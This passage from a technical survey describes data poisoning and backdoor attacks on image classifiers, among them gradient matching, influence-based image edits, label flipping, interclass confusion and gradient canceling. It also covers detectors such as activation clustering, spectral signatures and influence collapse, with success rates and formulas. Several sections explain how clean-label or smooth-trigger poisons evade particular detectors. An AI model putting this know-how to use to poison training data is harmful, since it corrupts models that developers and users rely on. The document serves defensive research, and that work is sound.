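These results are for $\varepsilon = 16$ and a surrogate with the same design as the victim. With 500 poisons and $\varepsilon = 8$, the rate was 37.3%. Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on other designs, and those made on groups of four surrogates that excluded the victim's design averaged between 54% and 58%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, the attack worked on 44% of stamped pictures for a ResNet-18.

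Under the same pixel bound, the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues had an average success rate of only 3.7% across three network designs. Souri and colleagues had to make the attack's patches fainter to meet the bound, so this result does not contradict its earlier success with visible patches.

The two most effective of six defences against the attack also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images. Differentially private training cut the attack's success rate to 13.1% and clean accuracy to 70.0%. Activation clustering, which looks for odd groups among a class's internal activations, cut the success rate to 15.2% and accuracy to 72.4%. A filter called Spectral Signatures kept accuracy at 89.9% but left the success rate at 37.2%. Neural Cleanse, which is designed to reconstruct a trigger from the trained model, never identified the backdoored class.

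Souri and colleagues also warn that individual results vary widely around the averages. For some pairs of classes, the model assigned nearly every stamped picture to class $t$, and for others it assigned few.

### Some pictures are much harder to attack

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures of airplanes. Each attack tried to make a model misread one picture as one of the nine wrong classes. They tried all nine classes for every picture and trained eight networks per attack. The average success rate was 78.9%, but few attacks were close to that average. About 59% of the attacks succeeded on all eight networks, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

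To predict which pictures are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 epochs and recorded how each network classified each picture after every epoch. A picture's score, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of its 4,000 classifications that were correct. The idea is that if networks classify a picture correctly early in training and continue to do so, it lies far from any class boundary.

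Xu and colleagues then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring pictures in each class, in 72,000 runs. For airplanes, the success rate was 47.3% in the high group and 93.8% in the low group. Attacks succeeded 22.2% of the time on one car with a score of 0.9988, and 98.6% of the time on another with a score of 0.0275. For some of the easy cases, the clean model already gave the attacker's answer. This happened in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and target class, and they left these out when they compared target classes.

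The score separates the extremes much better than it ranks ordinary pictures. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. The score is also more informative when the attacker has fewer poisons. With 1% of the training set poisoned, attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time on both high-scoring and low-scoring dogs. At 0.1%, or 50 images, they succeeded 26% of the time on high-scoring dogs and 66% on low-scoring ones.

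A simpler measure, the finished model's confidence in the correct answer, did not predict which images were easier to attack. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time on a group of airplanes with an average confidence of 0.9999, but only 46.8% of the time on a group at 0.9985. The model's answers over the course of training contain information that its final answer lacks.

The target class matters as well. Ships were misread as the hardest class in 67% of attacks and as the easiest in 93%. To predict this, Xu and colleagues start from a clean model and find the smallest single gradient step that makes it give the attacker's answer:

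$$\min\{\eta > 0 : f_{w-\eta g}(x^*) = t\},$$

where $f$ here stands for the model's chosen class. For eight of the ten victim classes, this step was longer on average for the hardest target class than for the easiest, as it should be. For cats and horses it was shorter.

The attacker in these tests knew the victim's training set, network design and training settings, so even the lower rates are for a well-informed attacker. The ergodic score also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, where the lowest-scoring pictures were sometimes the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images, 500 per class. CIFAR-100 has the same number per class, so the score may be unreliable there too.

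### Editing images through influence estimates

Gradient matching considers only the direction in which the poisons push the weights. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, instead use influence functions, the same tool as *Delta-Influence*, to estimate where the weights would settle. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the estimated effect on the log-probability of the attacker's class is

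$$\Delta \log p(t \mid x^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, g^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[g_i(\delta_i) - g_i(0)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change in a training image's gradient when the attacker edits its pixels. If $H$ were the identity matrix, the attacker would be aligning these changes with $g$, much as in gradient matching. The factor $H^{-1}$ emphasises directions in which the training loss is flat, where a small change in the gradient moves the model's weights a long way.

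*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) tested the idea on a network that told dogs from fish. Editing two of 1,800 training images changed the model's answer for 77% of 591 test images, and editing ten changed it for all but one. Those experiments retrained only the last layer. Influence-function estimates are much less dependable for a whole deep network, and the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that they poorly capture how modern networks depend on their data.

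Rosser and colleagues scaled the method up with an approximation of $H$ that needs less computation. They trained a very small residual network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs, used their estimate to choose 100 images to edit, and repeated only the last epoch with the edited images. Across 2,000 experiments, the probability of the attacker's class rose every time, and the share of test images that the model assigned to that class rose from 10% to 37.35%.

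The starting figure is 10% because the attack targeted all ten classes for each of 200 test images, including the class the model already chose. In the other 1,800 experiments, the attack changed the answer 547 times, a success rate of about 30%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. Replacing the 100 images with falsely labelled copies of the test image worked better than Infusion, but a check of the labels would catch those copies.

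Edits made for one network design sometimes worked on another, though weakly and unevenly. The effect also shrank when Rosser and colleagues repeated more of the training, up to a full run from random weights. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes this weakening as a problem on transformers and language models, but the experiment that varied the length of retraining used CIFAR-10. There is stronger evidence that Witches' Brew works on models trained from scratch, because Geiping and colleagues trained every victim model that way. Retraining from scratch on data edited by Infusion would probably weaken the attack, even if the developer found none of the edited images.

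## Which attacks use neither a trigger nor a single chosen picture?

Some manipulations make a model worse on ordinary pictures, either in every class or in two of them, whereas a backdoor harms only pictures that carry the trigger and Witches' Brew harms one picture. Gaussian poisoning barely changes the model's answers, but researchers use it to measure how much influence a set of training images still has on the model.

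### Random label flipping

The attacker picks a share $r$ of the training images at random and replaces each label with a random wrong one. With $K$ classes, a picture of a cat then has the label "cat" with probability $1-r$ and any particular wrong label with probability $r/(K-1)$. The correct label remains the most common one as long as

$$1 - r > \frac{r}{K-1}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad r < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

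With ten classes, the correct label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are flipped evenly across the wrong classes. If the attacker flips 20%, 80% of the cats keep the right label, and each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 2.2% of them. A classifier that learned these proportions exactly would be less confident, but it would still classify every cat correctly. With unlimited data, flipping 20% of the labels would therefore not reduce accuracy.

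Real training sets are limited, so wrong labels can outnumber correct ones by chance among a few similar pictures. The model then learns the wrong answer for that kind of picture. A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels. But the mislabelled cats push the weights towards nine different classes, so their effects partly cancel, whereas every picture with a BadNets patch pushes them in the same direction.

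Khan and Abusaqer, who found a loss of up to seven points on handwritten digits, repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They again used 8,000 training and 2,000 test pictures. The table shows accuracy on the test pictures, all of which had correct labels.

| Model | No flipped labels | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
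| Linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
| Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

The two linear models lost five to seven points of accuracy at their worst, and the random forest lost less than one. Macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, fell by about as much, so the damage was not confined to a few classes. Smaller differences in the table mean little. For example, the random forest scored higher with 20% of the labels wrong than with 5%, but only by ten test pictures and with a single random seed.

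Deep networks may lose even less accuracy. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) gave random wrong labels to 4,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then trained a 110-layer network on the full set. The network memorised the wrong labels, but the researchers detected no general effect on pictures it had not seen. Accuracy may not reveal all the harm, however. The researchers cite earlier work in which a small amount of random label noise made models much easier to fool with adversarial examples, which are test pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error.

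The attacker changes only the labels, so if 20% of them are wrong, deleting every mislabelled sample would needlessly discard a fifth of the pictures. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, make this objection to deletion in general and propose changing the model's weights as if the labels had been right from the start.

### Interclass Confusion

False labels do much more damage if the attacker concentrates them. Goel and colleagues introduced Interclass Confusion in the 2022 paper as a test for unlearning methods. The attacker takes equal numbers of images from two classes and swaps their labels. In the version used for corrective unlearning, the attacker swaps the labels of half of each class, labelling 2,500 cats "dog" and 2,500 dogs "cat" in CIFAR-10, or swapping the labels of 250 maples and 250 oaks in CIFAR-100.

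If an attacker spread 5,000 false labels at random over CIFAR-10, about 90% of the images in each class would keep the right label. If the attacker instead labelled 2,500 cats as dogs and 2,500 dogs as cats, only half of the images in those two classes would keep the right label, and the labels would no longer give any information about which images are cats and which are dogs.

The gradient shows what the network learns from such data. For a picture of a cat, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the cat score is $p_{\text{cat}} - 1$ if the label is "cat" and $p_{\text{cat}}$ if it is "dog", where $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability the model gives to "cat". If the attacker has swapped a share $s$ of the cats, the average slope is

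$$(1-s)(p_{\text{cat}} - 1) + s\,p_{\text{cat}} = p_{\text{cat}} - (1-s),$$

which is zero when $p_{\text{cat}} = 1-s$. For pictures of dogs, the balance lies at $p_{\text{cat}} = s$. When $s$ is one half, both values are 50%, so the best general rule gives the same answer for cats and dogs. Recognising a muzzle or the shape of an ear no longer helps to predict the label, and training has no reason to keep the two animals apart in the network's features. Goel and colleagues describe this as entangling the model's representations.

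The network can still reach a low training loss by memorising each picture's label. The 2022 paper illustrates this with two classes that a straight line could separate. If an attacker swaps half the labels in each class, a powerful model can fit nearly 100% of the training labels, but its accuracy on new pictures will be close to 50%. Deleting every mislabelled picture leaves half the data, all correctly labelled, and a new model trained on it should do far better. Goel and colleagues conclude that a repair method may have to teach the model something as well as remove something. Forgetting the false labels does not by itself teach a model to tell the classes apart.

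Overall accuracy can stay high despite this kind of damage. Cats and dogs make up 20% of CIFAR-10's test pictures, so a model that guessed between the two would lose at most about ten percentage points. Maples and oaks make up 2% of CIFAR-100's, so guessing between them would lower accuracy by at most about one point. On the classes the attacker left alone, Goel and colleagues' poisoned models were 92.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on CIFAR-100.

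The 2022 paper therefore uses targeted error, the share of test pictures from the two confused classes that the model assigns to the other class of the pair. If the pair is cats and dogs, a cat classified as a frog does not count. A model that guesses at random among ten classes has an ordinary error of 90% but a targeted error of 10%, so the measure separates confusion between the two classes from generally poor accuracy.

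### How many swapped labels are enough

On CIFAR-10, Goel and colleagues had to manipulate 10% of the training set to see clear effects, whereas 1% was enough for their patch trigger. They attribute the difference to the attacker being weaker, able to change labels but not pixels. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, each a tenth of the size, so swapping labels on 1% of the training set was enough. In both datasets, the attacker had to mislabel half of each of the two classes.

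With a smaller swap of a quarter of each class, which is 5% of CIFAR-10 or 0.5% of CIFAR-100, a cat or a maple is still three times as likely to have the right label as the wrong one. The researchers saw similar but weaker trends in this case. When they swapped a tenth of the maples and oaks, 0.2% of CIFAR-100, they found no clear effect on new pictures. The models still gave wrong answers for the mislabelled training pictures, which a developer who tested only on new pictures would miss.

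The 2022 paper gives 5% as the share of data corrupted in its main experiments, which seems to conflict with the later requirement of 10%. But it also lists 4,000 swapped images out of 40,000, which is 10%, and 2,000 from each class is again exactly half.

Training methods that discourage memorisation do not prevent the confusion. Goel and colleagues stopped training early and used CutMix, which combines parts of different training pictures so that the network never sees one alone. Together, these greatly reduced memorisation of the swapped labels, but the network still confused new pictures of the two classes about as often.

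### The same error without an attacker

Interclass Confusion can also happen by accident. Goel and colleagues point out that labelling instructions may not explain clearly how to tell two classes apart, and that a labelling process may have a systematic bias. Annotators who misunderstand the difference between maples and oaks will mislabel only those two classes, as an attacker would, so a developer can face the same repair problem without an attack.

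The test is an extreme version of such a mistake. Annotators would mislabel half of each class only if they were guessing. Real annotators probably label the easy pictures correctly and confuse the ambiguous ones, and they may err more often in one direction than the other. Labelling half of the clear cat pictures "dog" is more typical of an attack.

It makes sense for an attacker with a limited number of false labels to concentrate them. Goel and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lingam and colleagues, which shows that restricting random label flips to two classes causes the largest drop in the accuracy of the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier that anyone could derive from the corrupted labels. The 2022 paper reports similar trends for different pairs of classes, but the confusion was hardest to remove when the two classes looked alike, so the researchers chose cats with dogs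 and maples with oaks.

### Indiscriminate attacks

An indiscriminate attacker wants the model to do badly on all ordinary pictures. Random label flipping is the crudest way to try this. A more capable attacker chooses the poisons by optimisation. If $V$ is a set of ordinary pictures that the attacker uses to measure the damage, and $\delta$ stands for the changes to the poisoned training images, the attacker's problem is

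$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V} \ell\big(y, f_{w(\delta)}(x)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad w(\delta) = \arg\min_w L(w,\delta),$$

and $L(w,\delta)$ is the average training loss with the poisons included. The structure is the same as in Witches' Brew, but the attacker now tries to raise the loss on every picture in $V$ instead of lowering the loss for one wrong answer.

Early work attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the training examples on the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of it determine where the boundary lies, so a few well-placed poisons can shift the boundary used for every test picture. Training also has a single best solution, so the attacker can calculate how that solution moves when a training point changes. Khan and Abusaqer credit Biggio and colleagues with showing that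 crafted training points raise a support vector machine's test error, and call this one of the founding formulations of poisoning.

A deep network has no such single solution. An attack called Gradient Canceling, from Lu and colleagues (2023), avoids the nested problem by starting at the end. The attacker first finds weights $w_{\text{low}}$ with which the network performs badly, then changes the poisons so that all the training gradients at those weights add up to zero:

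$$\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \nabla_w \ell\big(y_i, f_{w_{\text{low}}}(x_i)\big) + \sum_{i \in \text{poisoned}} \nabla_w \ell\big(y_i, f_{w_{\text{low}}}(x_i+\delta_i)\big) \approx 0.$$

If training reaches $w_{\text{low}}$, the gradient gives no direction for moving away. But training from random weights may not reach that point, so the equation alone does not guarantee the damage.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues used this attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A network trained for only ten epochs on the data without the poisons reached 89.2% accuracy.

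| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1.5% | 81.67% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 77.20% |
| 1,250 | 2.5% | 69.62% |

Accuracy falls by about 8 points with the fewest poisons and 20 with the most. That is far more damage per image than random flipping causes, but the attacker had to know the training data, the training algorithm and the network's design.

### Why general damage is harder than a backdoor

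The equation for Gradient Canceling shows what an indiscriminate attacker is up against. At bad weights, the clean images produce a combined gradient that would improve the model, and the poisons have to cancel all of it. If $b$ is the poison rate, the average poison has to contribute

$$\frac{1-b}{b}$$

times as much as the average clean image, in the opposite direction. At a rate of 1.5% this factor is about 66, and at 2.5% it is 39. A backdoor attacker faces almost no such opposition, because clean pictures do not contain the trigger.

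Khan and Abusaqer tested attacks with and without a trigger on Fashion-MNIST, poisoning 400 training pictures in each case. Flipping labels without adding a trigger lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Stamping a white square on the pictures and relabelling them made the models misclassify at least 96.7% of stamped test pictures, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than 0.65 points.

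The attacker also cannot hide the result from a developer who checks clean accuracy, because the goal is to lower it. The attack can still waste a training run or delay a release, and the developer might blame a loss of a few points on bad luck or poorly chosen settings.

### Gaussian poisons

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed Gaussian poisons to show whether an unlearning method has really removed the influence of a set of training images. The tester takes some of the training images, adds random noise to each, and keeps a record of the noise:

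$$x_i' = x_i + \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \varepsilon^2 I).$$

The tester adds a separate random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The labels stay correct, and each image has different noise, so the network has no common pattern to connect with a class. The tester needs the training images but does not need to know the network's design or how the developer will train it.

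The noise still leaves a trace in the weights. In the linear classifier used earlier to explain the patch trigger, each training image contributes a gradient proportional to its pixel values. For a Gaussian poison those values are $x_i + \xi_i$, so each gradient step on that image moves the weights partly along the noise $\xi_i$.

To look for the trace, the tester computes how the loss of the finished model would change with the pixels of the original, noise-free image. This is the gradient $g_i = \nabla_x \ell(y_i, f_w(x_i))$, taken with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The statistic compares it with the recorded noise:

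$$I_i = \frac{\langle g_i, \xi_i\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g_i\|}.$$

Suppose the model is independent of the noise, either because it never trained on the poisons or because a perfect repair has removed their influence. Then we can treat $g_i$ as a fixed list of numbers. With only two pixels and $g_i = (3, 4)$, the numerator is $3\xi_1 + 4\xi_2$, a sum of independent normal variables. Its variance is $9\varepsilon^2 + 16\varepsilon^2 = 25\varepsilon^2$, so its standard deviation is $5\varepsilon$, which equals the denominator because $\|g_i\| = 5$. The same cancellation works for any gradient and any number of pixels, so $I_i$ follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

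Pawelczyk and colleagues find that when the model has trained on the poisons, the values still look normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 1, but their mean $\mu$ is above zero. The larger $\mu$ is, the more the model depends on the noise. A shift of 0.2 is hard to detect from a single image because it is small compared with a standard deviation of 1. But if the values are independent, the average over 750 images has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{750} = 0.037$, so a shift of 0.2 is more than five standard errors.

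The researchers turn this into a test that resembles membership inference, in which an auditor tries to tell whether a model was trained on a given sample. They mix values of $I_i$ computed with the recorded noise and values computed with fresh noise that was not used in training. The auditor flags a value as "recorded" if it exceeds a threshold. If no influence remains, the auditor flags recorded and fresh values at the same rate, whatever the threshold. The researchers usually choose a threshold of about 2.33, at which the auditor wrongly flags 1% of the fresh values.

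| Mean shift $\mu$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded noise correctly flagged | 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 37% |

These percentages follow from the normal distribution. The test needs only one trained model, because the auditor already knows what result to expect if the model did not train on the Gaussian poisons. Accurate membership tests for arbitrary training images can require hundreds of additional models, because the auditor has to learn what the loss on each image would be if the model had not trained on it.

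An attacker would gain almost nothing from the noise, because it has no significant effect on accuracy and does not make the classifier assign any picture to a chosen class. The paper describes the noise as visually undetectable, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments it had a variance of 0.32, which would be easy to see if pixel values range from 0 to 1. Visibility matters little in a test, since the tester already knows which images have the noise.

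A mean above zero shows that the model still depends on the deleted images. This fails the privacy standard, but it does not necessarily mean that corrective unlearning has failed, because leftover traces of harmless noise do not make the model's answers wrong. A mean of zero does not prove that the model is safe either, because a method might remove the faint effect of random noise and still leave a strong backdoor in place.

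## Why does a detector catch one attack and miss another?

A detector looks for a particular side effect of poisoning, such as fine grain in an image or an odd group in the network's features, and misses attacks that don't produce it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Delta-Influence*, which used 500 poisons in each training set, the frequency detector of Zeng and colleagues found 93.6% of the Witches' Brew poisons but only 3.2% of the smooth-trigger poisons. A person comparing images with their labels would catch the smooth-trigger poisons and miss the Witches' Brew ones, because only the smooth-trigger images have false labels.

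### Traces in the pixels

The frequency detector is built on the assumption that tampering adds fine detail. It doesn't use labels, so labelling a poisoned image correctly doesn't help the attacker evade it. Witches' Brew limits the size of each pixel change, but not how abruptly the changes vary between neighbouring pixels. The resulting patterns probably contain a lot of fine detail, much like the random noise in the detector's training examples.

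The smooth trigger's low-pass filter removes this grain. The detector caught only 3.2% of smooth-trigger images. If it still wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it could hardly tell the two apart. Zeng and colleagues add that methods which reconstruct a trigger from the finished model also fail, because they often assume the trigger is a local patch.

The frequency detector is also very sensitive to mistakes in the set of clean pictures it learns from. Han and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which one poisoned picture among 100 supposedly clean ones made the detector perform worse than a random baseline. Such mistakes are likely with clean-label attacks, which alter an image's pixels but leave it with a correct label. In the same work, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons.

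### Odd groups in the network's features

Some detectors examine how the trained network represents each image. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the network gives poisoned and clean images the same label for different reasons. It labels a real airplane "airplane" because it recognises features of airplanes, but it gives a stamped truck that label because it recognises features of trucks together with the patch. This difference should be visible in the activations, the numbers that the neurons of the last hidden layer produce.

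The method, activation clustering, has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, and group the images by class.
3. Compress each image's activations into a shorter list of numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
5. Decide whether either cluster contains poisons.

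The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, whereas in a poisoned class the smaller cluster's share of the images was about the same as the share that were poisoned. They also propose a slower test, in which the developer trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify that cluster's images. The developer treats the cluster as poisoned if $l/p < 1$, where $l$ is the number of images that the new model assigns to their given label and $p$ is the number it assigns to the most common other class.

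"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" reports that, in experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means put more than 99% of the poisons in a different cluster from the legitimate data. All these poisons had false labels. A clean-label attack would pass the retraining test, in which a new model trained without a cluster classifies the examples in it, even if k-means isolated every poison. Suppose one cluster holds exactly the 500 altered frogs of a Witches' Brew attack. They still look like frogs, so the new model might classify 450 of them as frogs and 20 as cats, the next most common class. The ratio of frogs to cats is 22.5, high enough for the test to accept the whole cluster as legitimate.

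Clustering can fail when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, for which the features of poisoned and clean images overlap. Results can also differ sharply between two clean-label backdoors. Han and colleagues found that activation clustering reduced the poison success rate from 91.2% to 4.3% for Narcissus, which adds an optimised pattern to the whole image. It reduced the rate only from 89.7% to 89.2% for a version of BadNets that keeps labels correct and carefully selects which images to stamp.

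Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a shifted group without dividing the class into clusters. For each class, they compute the average feature vector $\bar\phi$ and find the direction $v$ in which the images' features vary most. Each image then gets an outlier score:

$$\tau_i = \big\langle \phi(x_i) - \bar\phi,\ v\big\rangle^2.$$

If the poisons form a group some distance from the clean images, the features vary strongly along the line between the two groups. The direction $v$ therefore tends to follow that line, and the poisons get high scores. In one experiment, adding stamped images of planes labelled "bird" raised the largest singular value of the bird class, a measure of the spread along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The developer deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains.

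Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisons among the images with one label, and suppose that the variance within each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A sufficient condition is

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where the two $\mu$ are the groups' average feature vectors. If 500 falsely labelled images join 5,000 real airplanes, $\varepsilon$ is $1/11$ and the averages must be about $\sqrt{66} \approx 8.1$ standard deviations apart. With only 50 poisons, the required distance is about 25. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, and the method can work at smaller distances. But the formula shows why a small group has to stand out more.

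False labels help to create this distance, because the network has to use the trigger to separate stamped trucks from ordinary ones. An attacker removes the distance by keeping the poisons' features close to those of the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes such an attack and tests it against a detector that was given the poisoned class and allowed to flag 135 images to find 100 poisons. The detector found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them for one pair.

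### Tracing an error back to training images

Clustering and spectral signatures can be run without a misclassified picture. Influence functions start from one and estimate how each training image affected it. Let $x^*$ be the affected test point and $t$ the wrong answer the model gave. The derivation in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* imagines giving training image $i$ slightly more weight in the training loss. The model's weights then settle in a slightly different place, and the loss on the test point changes at the rate

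$$I_i = -\,g_*^{\top} H^{-1} g_i.$$

Each of the three factors has its own meaning:

- $g_i = \nabla_w \ell(y_i, f_w(x_i))$ is the gradient of the training image's loss. It is long if the model fits the image badly, so outliers can have a lot of influence.
- $H$ is the same matrix of second derivatives that Infusion uses. It measures how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in the weights.
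- $g_* = \nabla_w \ell(t, f_w(x^*))$ measures how the loss for the wrong answer responds to each weight.

Removing an image reduces its weight by $1/N$, which changes the test loss by about $-I_i/N$. A negative $I_i$ means the image lowers the loss for the wrong answer, and so contributes to the error.

Suppose a network has two weights and $H$ is diagonal, with entries 10 and 0.1. The other training images constrain the first weight strongly and the second hardly at all. If $g_* = (1, 1)$, a training image with gradient $(1, 0)$ has an influence of −0.1, and one with gradient $(0, 1)$ has an influence of −10. The two gradients are the same size, but the second image has a hundred times the influence. In an experiment with handwritten 1s and 7s, leaving out $H^{-1}$ made every training image of a 7 appear to help the model recognise a test picture of a 7. Including it correctly showed that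 some of them were harmful.

For a network with ten million weights, $H$ has $10^{14}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from smaller matrices. *Usable XAI* (2024) writes the resulting score as a sum over layers $l$, here with the sign from the formula above:

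$$I_i^{\text{EK-FAC}} = -\sum_l \big(g_*^{(l)}\big)^{\top}\big(G_l + \lambda_l \mathrm{Id}\big)^{-1} g_i^{(l)},$$

where $G_l$ approximates the curvature of layer $l$ and $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. The product of the first two factors is the same for every training image, so the developer computes it only once. The damping term $\lambda_l$ prevents division by values close to zero. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which first applied EK-FAC to influence functions, set it to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. In the two-weight example, $\lambda$ would be 0.505 and the influences would become −0.095 and −1.65. The second image would then have 17 times the influence of the first, instead of 100 times.

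*TRAK* (2023) instead replaces the network with a linear approximation, in which a small change to the weights has a proportional effect on the output. According to the paper, the method needs a differentiable model, and its accuracy depends on how well the approximation fits the network.

These methods have trouble with poisoning because many poisons have the same effect on the model. If a developer deletes one of 500 BadNets poisons and retrains, the other 499 maintain the backdoor, so the true effect of the deletion is almost zero. The simplest way to estimate the effect of deleting a group is to add up the estimates for its members, but a sum of near-zero effects cannot show that deleting all 500 would remove the backdoor. *Rescaled Influence Functions*, by Rubinstein and Hopkins, reports that influence functions are often imprecise, and tend to underestimate the effect of removing samples,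 when a model has about as many parameters as training samples or more. A ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 images has far more parameters than training samples.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of a strictly convex loss, which deep networks do not have. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* found that the formula's estimates still correlated with the results of retraining a small convolutional network. That test removed one image at a time and retrained from the existing weights, so it is weak evidence about large groups of poisoned images and training from scratch.

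Clean images can also make poisons hard to find. When a model labels a stamped truck as an airplane, thousands of clean airplane images in its training data also contributed to that prediction, so a ranking by influence can mix them with the poisons. *Delta-Influence* reports that EK-FAC and TRAK often fail to identify the poisoned images behind an error.

### Looking for a collapse in influence

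Delta-Influence tries to separate the poisons from other influential images by measuring how influence changes. It uses transformations that should break the link between the poisons and the affected test point but leave the influence of clean images largely intact. The developer needs one affected test point and no knowledge of the type of attack:

1. Compute the influence of every training image on the affected test point.
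2. Apply a transformation that combines random relabelling with a change to the image.
3. Compute the influence scores again, and subtract the old score from the new one.
4. Mark every training image whose score has fallen by more than a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat with other transformations, and flag the images marked in enough of them.

The study calls a large fall "influence collapse". This makes sense only if a positive score means that an image supports the model's answer. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses that convention, which reverses the sign of the formula above. Let $s_i = -I_i$ be the score before the transformation $\kappa$ and $s_i^{(\kappa)}$ the score after it. The method looks for a strongly negative

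$$\Delta_i(\kappa) = s_i^{(\kappa)} - s_i.$$

A classifier with one weight per pixel and class shows how the two kinds of change work. If we ignore $H$, the score is the product of a label part and an image part:

$$s_i = \big\langle p(x^*) - e_t,\ p(x_i) - e_{y_i}\big\rangle\,\langle x^*, x_i\rangle.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, and $e_y$ has a 1 for class $y$ and a 0 for every other class. The second product is large if the two pictures are bright in the same places.

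Suppose a classifier has two classes, 1 and 7. The affected test picture is a stamped 7, and the training set contains another stamped 7 with the false label "1". The classifier gives "1" a probability of 0.9 for both pictures, so the label part of the score is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. If the pictures share nine white pixels in the patch and have an overlap of 20 elsewhere, the score is $0.02 \times 29 = 0.58$. Changing either picture's label to "7" changes the label part to −0.18 and the score to −5.22, a fall of 5.80. For a real 1 in the training set with the same probability and an overlap of only 10 with the test picture, the score falls from 0.20 to −1.80, a fall of 2.00. A threshold of 4 would separate the two training pictures.

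In this example, relabelling multiplies both scores by the same number, which widens the existing gap between the poison and the real 1 but does not test for the patch itself. Changing the image does test for it. If the change removes the nine shared pixels and leaves the labels alone, the poison's score falls from 0.58 to 0.40, while the real 1 stays at 0.20 because it never had the patch. Combining results from several transformations can also help, since any one of them may leave the trigger intact.

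Delta-Influence found 99% of the poisons for the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, but 19.4% for Witches' Brew. The method's assumptions suggest that the gap comes from how strongly each poison influences the affected test point. A patch links each poison strongly to that point, but Witches' Brew has no shared pattern and spreads its effect over hundreds of images. Any one poison may therefore have no more influence than an ordinary image, and a fall in its score would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

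### What the flagged images cost

A detector can find every poison by flagging the whole training set, so the share it finds, called recall, has to be read together with precision, the share of flagged images that really are poisoned. The two give the number of images that the developer would have to delete or inspect:

$$\text{images flagged} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{number of poisons}}{\text{precision}}.$$

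In the *Delta-Influence* experiments with Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures found 484 of the 500 poisons (96.8%), far more than Delta-Influence did. But the precision of spectral signatures was 1.4%, so the method flagged about $484/0.014 \approx 34{,}600$ of the 50,000 training images. The table shows the same calculation for both methods.

| | Spectral signatures | Delta-Influence |
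|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.8% | 19.4% |
| Precision | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Poisons found | 484 | 97 |
| Images flagged | about 34,600 | about 2,900 |
| Clean images flagged | about 34,100 | about 2,800 |
| Poisons left | 16 | 403 |
| Images left | about 15,400 | about 47,100 |
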